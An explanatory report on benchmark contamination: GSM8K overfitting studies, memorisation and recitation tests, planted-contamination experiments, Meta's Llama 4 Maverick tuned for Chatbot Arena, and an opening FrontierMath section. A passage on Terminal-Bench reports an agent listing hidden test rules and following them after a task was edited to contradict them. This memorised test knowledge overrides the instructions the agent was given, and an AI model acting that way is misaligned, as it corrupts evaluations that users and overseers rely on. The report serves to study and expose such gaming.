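A benchmark score is also hard to interpret if the model has trained on the test questions. Researchers have studied this problem closely with GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), a set of maths word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. The other problems also need only basic arithmetic. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, all public.

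By mid-2024, the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K. Either they had learned grade-school maths, or their developers had fitted them to this test.

### Ways of fitting a model to a test

Accidental contamination is hard to avoid. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people quickly copy a new benchmark into code repositories, forums and other datasets. The questions also spread through blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions, according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026). A developer who removes the original file from the training data may therefore still train on many of its questions.

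Some developers deliberately put test items in their training data, either word for word or reworded. A problem about Maria, who sends a three-page letter to two cousins every Monday and Friday, has the same solution as the one about James. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites research in which such paraphrases got past filters that look for matching text. Researchers agree that test items don't belong in training data, and rewording them does not make this acceptable.

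Training on a benchmark's own training questions is widely accepted, since that is what they are for. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, note that many popular datasets for teaching models to follow instructions contain such questions or derive from them. A developer can also generate many new problems in the test's style, or look for web pages that resemble it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a program that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, so that developers can keep only the highest-scoring tenth of the text.

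Finally, a developer can keep whichever version of a model scores best. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training data partly by comparing benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider most of these indirect methods acceptable, or at least unavoidable. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls them "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for training on the test items themselves.

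The accepted methods can still make a score misleading. A model trained on half a million problems like GSM8K's may be very good at such problems but only average at other maths.

### GSM1k: 1,205 new problems

The most direct way to measure overfitting is to write new problems of the same kind and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this with a set called GSM1k in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their employer, Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write and check the problems without help from language models.

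The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new one that took as many. Other people then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. Their answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, which might have made them harder for models, so the team removed another 170 to make the two sets match.

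The team then tested whether people could tell the two sets apart. In 1,205 attempts to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, people were right 21.8% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and a difference that small could be chance. Fourteen other people had 15 minutes for each set and solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new problems were no harder and perhaps slightly easier.

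The models with the largest drop scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models had a gap at almost every size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on GSM1k. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models had little or no gap.

For a model that scores about 80%, the difference between its scores on tests of these sizes has a standard error of 1.6 points. A gap of 8 points is not chance, but a gap of 2 or 3 points in a single model could be. Gaps in nearly every model of a family are better evidence.

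Even the overfitted models had learned some maths. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the good results of the leading models. The developers may have cleaned the training data more carefully, or the models may be able to solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. The team thinks the second is more likely, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If so, the small gap shows that the GSM8K score fairly measures ability on such problems. It does not show that the training data was clean, because a model that can solve every problem of this kind will do equally well on both sets even if it has memorised all of GSM8K.

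### Whether memory explains the gaps

Zhang and colleagues also measured how familiar each model was with GSM8K's test items. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. For an item with *c* characters and tokens *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The result is negative, and a value closer to zero means the model predicts the text better. Dividing by the number of characters makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently.

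The rank correlation between this measure and the gap was 0.36, which would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Models that had memorised more of GSM8K probably overfit more, but the relation is weak. The Llemma models assigned high probability to the items yet had almost no gap. Their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, so a little contamination does not necessarily raise the score.

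Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B, had one of the largest gaps, although it did not predict the text of the test items especially well. It was trained using a second model that rates each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training passed on information about the correct steps. They also mention developers who collect training data similar to the benchmark or choose the final version of a model by its benchmark score. Either practice can produce a gap even if the model never sees a test item.

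### GSM-Symbolic and the dispute over reasoning

Writing new problems by hand is slow, so Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), a team mostly from Apple, generated them automatically in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables, and set conditions to keep each problem sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They made 50 versions of each problem, giving 50 sets of 100, and tested 25 models.

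For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was in the upper part of the range of scores on the new sets. Changing only the names made little difference on average, but changing the numbers lowered the scores. Scores also varied between sets, and Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart.

In another experiment, the team added irrelevant details to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Scores fell for every model, in one case by over 65%.

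Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and were imitating solution steps from their training data. The variation between sets is weak evidence for this. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. The expected spread is smaller if some problems are always easy, but any solver who makes occasional mistakes, human or model, would score differently on different sets. The kiwi problem reveals a real weakness, but ignoring a distraction is a different skill from solving the original problem, so that result does not show how far the models had overfitted to GSM8K.

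The drop after changing the numbers is more relevant. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated this comparison with 20 of the models. They accounted for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems, and found a statistically significant change in only eight models. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. After they adjusted for the larger numbers, the drop remained significant for only four of the eight.

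The explanation seems to differ between models. The score of Microsoft's phi-2 no longer dropped significantly when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, so it probably set up the problems correctly but miscalculated. For Gemma 2 9B and Mistral's Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. Models from both families had also shown gaps on GSM1k.

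A drop that isn't significant may still be real, because with only 100 original problems a fall of two or three points is hard to detect. But the 21 models whose scores shifted in the same direction all answered the same 100 originals, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. If those originals happened to have easier numbers, most models would do better on them. Together, the two studies support the conclusion that some models were overfitted by a few points, but not the claim that language models in general cannot reason. The re-analysis covers no model with more than 30 billion parameters.

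### Looking for test items in the training data

Testing a model on new problems can reveal overfitting but not its cause. Someone with access to the training data can search it for the test items, often by looking for 13-word sequences that appear in both. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) reports such a search of 55 billion tokens of web text. Fewer than 4% of the benchmark items had a match, and most matches came from the web pages the items were based on, such as those on WikiHow, rather than from copies of the answer key. The method can therefore produce false positives, and it misses reworded items.

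*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) also checks for these. It compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including GSM8K's, and looks for near-duplicates and similar meanings as well as identical passages. This is practical for a small training set but much harder for one with trillions of tokens. Most companies also keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to look for traces of the test in the model itself.

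One sign that a model has trained on test items is that it assigns their exact wording an unusually high probability, which the GSM1k study measured. But a text can also be predictable because its wording is conventional, and later training changes the probabilities. Of all the models in that study, the base version of Mixtral 8x22B assigned GSM8K the lowest probability and the version trained to follow instructions assigned it the highest, yet the gaps between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores were similar.

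The order of the questions can also suggest that a model was trained on a benchmark. A benchmark file lists its questions in an arbitrary order, so a model that assigns this order a higher probability than a shuffled one has probably seen the file. The test can miss this if the developer shuffled the questions before training, or if the model learned them from separate web pages.

A tester can also give the model the first half of a question and ask it to finish the rest. An exact match suggests that the model has memorized the question, but it may also have guessed the rest from the first half, especially if the problem is short and has a standard form.

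*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a stricter version, which gives the model no part of the item it is supposed to recite. The researchers gave five solved examples and a test question to *base models*, which have learned to continue text but not to chat. They let each model keep writing after its answer and checked whether it produced other items from the same test. A match counted only if the question, any options and the reference answer were all complete. They ignored differences in capital letters and spacing but accepted no paraphrases.

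Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 80.1% of GSM8K's test items. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, it recited 96.3% of the problems with their reference solutions, often in the original order, and reproduced the typo "examble". This is very strong evidence that the test files were in its training data. The researchers then recalculated each model's score with every recited item marked wrong.

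| Base model | GSM8K test items recited | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, and its GSM8K score drops from 91.2 to 17.2. The lower score is a poor measure of its ability, because a model that recites 80.1% of the items can score at most 19.9 under this rule. ERNIE solved about 86% of the items it had not recited (17.2 / 19.9) and, by the same calculation, about 92% of those it had. This 6-point gap is similar to Phi-2's on GSM1k. It could understate the effect of having seen the items, since the model may also have seen some that it did not recite, or it could partly reflect differences in difficulty.

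A model can recite a test item exactly without having memorised it. All four models appeared to recite 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but its sentences come in nearly identical pairs, so a model that sees one can produce the other. A model that recites nothing may still have trained on the test, because it can learn an answer without being able to repeat the whole item.

### Planting test items on purpose

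To measure how much contamination helps, researchers deliberately add test items to a model's training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. One copy was trained on 15,000 clean examples. Another was trained on 13,735 examples, made up of 10,000 clean ones and three repetitions of six complete benchmarks.

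The clean copy averaged 42.5% on the six benchmarks, and the contaminated one 53.3%. The gain varied widely. On the 2025 questions from AIME, an American maths competition, the score rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, while on another competition set it stayed at 77.5%. The model evidently had not memorised every answer after three repetitions, since it still got 60% of the AIME questions wrong. But the planted examples had a large effect given that there were fewer than 4,000 of them. On two of the benchmarks, the contaminated copy beat one trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

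These items entered training during *fine-tuning*, a short additional stage at the end. Items that appear earlier have less effect on the final score. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) inserted benchmark questions partway through the training of OLMo, an open model, and then continued with ordinary text. The gain in score from those questions shrank considerably. A version with 5.9 times as many parameters needed about 5.9 times as much further text for the gain to shrink to the same degree.

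*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication that also found substantial forgetting. However, when the researchers had planted each question 144 times, the effect was still statistically significant after the model had trained on five times as much text as a standard rule recommends for its size.

A test question that appeared only once, early in training, has therefore probably lost most of its effect by the time a company releases the model. Contamination is a greater concern when test questions appear many times or near the end of training. Evidence of contamination alone doesn't show which of these happened, so it can't show how many points the model gained from it.

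### Giving every model the same practice

A model can also gain an advantage from practising the kind of task in a test, without seeing any of the items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this *training on the test task*. They compared 56 base models and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. To separate the effect of practice from that of size, they fitted the formula

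$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the amount of computation in its training, and *r* is the accuracy expected from guessing. The constant *c<sub>e</sub>* marks the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and *α* measures how fast they improve after that. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead at the same amount of computation.

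Newer models led older ones by 19 points on GSM8K and 7 on MMLU. The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same set of about 600,000 maths problems and tested them on GSM8K again. The older models improved much more, and the lead almost disappeared. The same happened on MMLU after fine-tuning on other multiple-choice questions. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved by 21.

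An experiment with two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, shows that format alone can produce such a lead. The usual version compares the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, and newer models had no significant advantage on it. When the team presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models were well ahead. Memorising the questions couldn't have produced that lead, because both versions used the same questions.

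The interpretation is less clear for GSM8K. Training on six hundred thousand maths problems teaches a model more than a format, so the older models may have caught up by learning maths. In that case, the newer models' lead was a real difference in ability, gained from similar training earlier. Someone who wants to use a model without training it further has good reason to prefer one already trained on such problems.

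Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried to give models practice without teaching them new material. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model first practises on a single problem with a known answer, which shows it the format. It then answers each benchmark question repeatedly and is rewarded for the answer it gives most often. It isn't given the answer key, so any improvement has to come mostly from abilities it already had.

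They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for maths, and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. Before the practice, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards, the lead almost vanished, which suggests that much of the reported progress in reasoning was familiarity with the task. One exception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead. It had learned from the solutions of a much stronger model and probably gained new abilities from them.

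Practising on the test questions could itself cause overfitting, even without the answers. To check this, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of the questions in MATH-500, a harder maths test, and found that they scored nearly the same on both halves. Fine-tuning on chosen problems, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, has a different weakness, which is that the score depends on which problems are chosen. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on different collections of maths problems, its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points.

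Benchmarks also agree more when all models have had the same preparation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, so they put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After every model had trained on each benchmark's own training questions, tau rose to 0.76, or 88% of pairs. Between GSM8K and another maths test, MathQA, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84. The new rankings are most useful for someone who plans to train a model further for a particular job. All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

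### Altered tasks for the agents of 2026

GSM8K is now too easy to distinguish the best models, so researchers apply the same idea to harder tests. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE and changes a requirement or the starting code, for example by asking for lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones.

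Both drops are larger than any on GSM1k, but the altered tasks may be harder because an added requirement gives a model another chance to make a mistake. Comparing two models' scores cannot separate difficulty from overfitting. For GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues could show that people found it no harder than GSM8K.

The researchers also looked for more direct signs of memorization in Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks an agent solves by typing commands. They checked whether an agent mentioned rules that it had not been given but that were in the hidden tests. Kimi-K3.1-Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks and the older Kimi-K3 on one. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, the newer model included such rules on 34 of 66 tasks and the older one on 6.

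A judge model counted these cases, and some may have innocent explanations. In one task, the agent has to harmonise a melody for four voices in the style of Bach, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Music textbooks give standard ranges for each voice, so the model might have known them without seeing the test. A result from an earlier audit of the same model is harder to explain this way: when researchers edited a task so that it contradicted one of the hidden rules, the model kept following the hidden rule.

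## Llama 4: a model version tuned for a leaderboard

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own questions and vote for the better of two answers, so developers have no fixed set of questions or answer key to train a model on. They can still tune a model to the voters' tastes, as Meta did in April 2025 with a version of Llama 4 Maverick.

### How votes become ratings

A visitor to the Arena types any request and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one model, calls a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in the site's first nine months, an average of 8,000 per model. The operators started at the University of California, Berkeley, and have published under the names LMSYS, then LMArena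 and now Arena.

A model's share of wins would be a poor rating, because it depends on which opponents the model happened to meet. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength *ξ* and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

This has the same form as the Rasch model, with an opponent in place of a test item. A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. The Arena then converts them to the scale of Elo ratings in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If *R* is the rating on that scale,

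$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A 100-point lead therefore implies a win rate of 64%. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared. The formula assumes that a single number describes a model's strength, but a model that is better at jokes than at code will get a different rating when visitors ask for more code.

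### An experimental Maverick in second place

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 as an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That rating put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the programmer Simon Willison reported the ranking, then added a correction because he had missed that the experimental version was not the one Meta had released.

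Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users noticed the model they could download lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard. On 8 April, the Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also promised to update its rules and test the released model. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the released Maverick ranked 32nd by 12 April.

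Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many custom versions and that this one was optimised for conversation. The Arena's rules did not specifically forbid such versions, and the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental" (Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*). But the announcement used the 1417 rating to promote Maverick, and many readers would have assumed the rating belonged to the model they could download.

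The fall of 30 places doesn't mean that the released model was bad. It ranked 15th of 101 models at release on Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which combines many benchmarks. The lists contain different models, so 15th and 32nd are not directly comparable, but neither rank supports a claim to second place.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used "different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Suppose one version of a model scores 80 on a maths test and 60 on a chat test, and another scores 60 and 80. A developer could report the better result on each test and claim 80 on both, although each version averages 70.

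LeCun's account suggests that the problem went beyond the Arena, but he did not list the benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving to start a company built on a rival approach. He was in a position to know how Meta's management reacted, though, and he said that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

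### How length and formatting sway the votes

The published battles showed that the experimental Maverick gave long, heavily formatted answers. The Arena already knew that such answers tend to win. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction that adds four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula: length, and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, the feature is

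$$z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. After putting all the features on a common scale, the program estimates their effects together with the models' strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

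Each *γ* measures how strongly one feature affects the votes, and *ξ* now estimates the model's strength for answers of the same style. *γ* was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for the other three features. If two models were equally strong, the one whose answer was longer by one standard deviation would therefore win about 56% of the time, as if it had a 43-point lead.

| Model | Rank before the correction | Rank after it |
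|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The correction can be too large. A longer answer may win because it explains each step of a solution, and the formula would treat part of that real advantage as style. LMSYS acknowledges this and says it hopes to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

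The correction also did not account for tone. After the Llama 4 affair, the Arena added the number of emojis and had a language model rate each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. The experimental Maverick then dropped in the ranking. Arena reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but most of that advantage seems to come from other differences between the answers. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that, with all the factors in the formula, length had a coefficient of 0.238 and a very positive tone had 0.029, while emojis had almost no effect at -0.004. The emojis made the experimental version easy to recognise, but these averages are not evidence that they won it many votes.

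### Twenty-seven private versions

Three weeks after the affair, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that the Arena's practices favoured large companies. The Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names, see the results privately and choose which model to release. From January to March 2025, the researchers collected battles from the site and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 versions to Meta, all tested in the month before Llama 4's release, and ten to Google. Another 16 Meta versions appeared on the Arena's leaderboard for models that can read images. A model can misidentify its maker, so these counts are approximate.

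Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say the project began when they noticed that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals.

Singh and colleagues found that the Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. One model from Google and one from OpenAI each took part in up to 34% of battles on their busiest days, while the startup Reka's highest daily share was 3.3%. These are maximums, so the usual difference was smaller. Over the longer period, Google received an estimated 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI an estimated 20.4%.

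More battles also give a company more questions to learn from. A company that runs its own model receives every question the Arena sends it. Developers whose models run on someone else's computers could request only 20% of the data from their battles. The questions are useful because many come up again. Of those asked in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

The Arena also stops showing older models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on the questions people asked while it was active. Russian questions rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model with unusually good Russian would be underrated if the Arena had retired it before the increase.

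### The best of 27 equally good versions

Testing many versions and publishing only the highest rating raises the published rating, even if the versions are all equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating plus sampling noise, and the highest one has usually been raised by that noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest of 27 ratings for equally good versions will be, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the true value.

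To convert this to rating points, suppose a model receives *n* votes against opponents of equal strength with known ratings, and no battle ends in a tie. The standard error of its *ξ* is about 2/√*n*, and one unit of *ξ* equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. The standard error of the rating is therefore about 347/√*n* points.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, with 1,000 votes each | In points, with 3,000 votes each |
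|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

With 3,000 votes per version, Meta could have expected to gain about 13 points from luck alone. That implies a win rate of only 52% against an equal opponent, but it can move a model up several places where ratings are close together.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same small model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, and it means that a developer who could publish only the higher rating would have gained four places by chance.

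The researchers also simulated the effect and reported much larger gains, about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points for ten in another. The Arena replied that these numbers depend on a spread between versions that the researchers chose arbitrarily. The two figures imply very different spreads, with standard deviations of about 27 and 65 points. The Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. It also says the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. If the old votes still count, 3,000 new ones would cut a 13-point excess to about 6.5.

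But a developer's versions usually differ, so picking the highest-rated one has a larger effect, which new votes do not remove. If the true ratings of 27 versions had a standard deviation of 20 points and each version received 3,000 votes, the highest measured rating would be about 42 points above their average. About 38 of those points would reflect a real preference among voters. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of a larger Aya model that had done about equally well in Cohere's internal tests. The Arena rated them 38 points apart, though some of that gap could be noise.

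LMArena says this helps developers find their best models, and calls it "a positive thing" when testing helps companies fit models to millions of people's preferences. Whether this is good depends on how well the votes represent what other users need. Singh and colleagues note that the Arena's visitors are disproportionately software developers, and that one set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The site also limits each question to 12,000 characters, which largely excludes long business documents, so a company could pick the version these visitors like best over one that is more accurate on such documents.

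Neither calculation explains how the experimental Maverick reached second place. Singh and colleagues could not see the ratings of Meta's private versions, so it is unclear whether Meta chose this one because it had the highest rating. The difference between the two versions is a much better explanation than luck for the released model's rank of 32nd.

### Training on questions from the Arena

To estimate how much training on the Arena's data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. The copies had the same amount of training, but battles from the Arena made up 0% of the data for the first, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The researchers then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the Arena's visitors. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

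| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models had overfitted to the Arena's kind of question. However, MMLU mainly tests knowledge, which a short round of fine-tuning rarely improves. The Arena data could have taught the models to answer difficult requests better without affecting their MMLU scores. A stronger test would have used new chat questions from people who don't visit the Arena.

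The Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and a judge model instead of human voters, so the 112% gain is not evidence of a gain on the Arena itself. ArenaHard's ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, but that correlation was measured on ordinary models and might not hold for a model that has learned a style the judge likes. The experiment is good evidence that the data helps on similar questions, but the size of the gain with human voters is unknown.

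### Which criticisms survive the Arena's reply

The Arena first responded that it prevents companies from simply reporting their highest score: "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed by this answer. A company can look at all its private scores before deciding which model to release, so it can still choose the one that scored highest. Willison asked for a footnote beside each top model stating how many versions the company had tested and how they scored.

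The Arena's objection to the count of open models was better supported. It disputed a figure of 8.8% for their share and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, not open-weight ones such as Llama. The paper lists the two groups separately, with open-source models at 8.9% and open-weight models at 29.7%. Together they make 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree. Both also put the share of companies with closed models at around 60%.

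The Arena confirmed that it samples models unequally, showing the best ones more often, whoever makes them, because visitors prefer them. That is a reasonable way to run a free website, but it gives the leading companies more data.

The Arena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any developer could submit as many versions as the system had room for, and it had tested nine for Cohere. But in the same reply it promised to "explicitly state" in a future policy that everyone may test multiple versions, which suggests the old policy had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from universities in the months they studied.

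### What the Arena has changed

The rule change that most directly addresses the Llama 4 affair covers models listed on the leaderboard before their public release. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The model must be public within two weeks of its score. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

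To address lucky scores, the Arena first promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Since September 2025, it has applied a "preliminary" label to every model that was tested anonymously before release, until enough new votes arrive, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The site now publishes a list of retired models and gives less weight to battles between models that appear often. Beside each rank, it shows the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow (Arena).

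The Arena did not adopt the main recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which were to publish the score of every version tested and to limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. Developers may still test several versions privately, withdraw any of them and receive the conversations. A visitor therefore can't tell whether the model in first place was the only version its developer tested or the best of 27.

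In March 2026, the Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, which brought two new biases into the votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies had an advantage. The Arena now corrects for both the same way it corrects for length.

In June 2026, the Arena added a leaderboard for agents that uses signals from people's work with them, such as whether users download the resulting files or express disapproval. One signal measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command, so an agent that never made a mistake earned no credit. In October, the Arena replaced that signal with the rate of failed commands.

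## FrontierMath: a secret test that one tested company could see

Unlike Chatbot Arena, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath has an answer key that a developer could learn, which Epoch AI tries to protect by keeping nearly all of the problems secret. When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, no model could solve more than 2% of the problems.

### Original problems that a program can grade

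More than 60 mathematicians wrote the first problems. The full first version had 350 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Tiers 1–3 had 300, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 had 50 at research level. Epoch AI published only 12 problems as samples.

Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits an answer. It submits a short Python function called `answer()`, and the grader checks the value the function returns. This value is usually a large integer or a complicated expression, so a guess is almost never correct.

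This makes grading easy, but it doesn't check whether the reasoning was sound. Jay Pantone, who studies combinatorics, found that models had solved two of his problems validly but with numerical shortcuts he had not intended (Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5.4 Pro apparently took a shortcut on another problem by using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

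Secrecy was meant to keep the problems out of training data and stop developers from tuning models to them. Each problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, so the benchmark would be hard to replace if it leaked.

### Who owned the problems

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its support (The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*).

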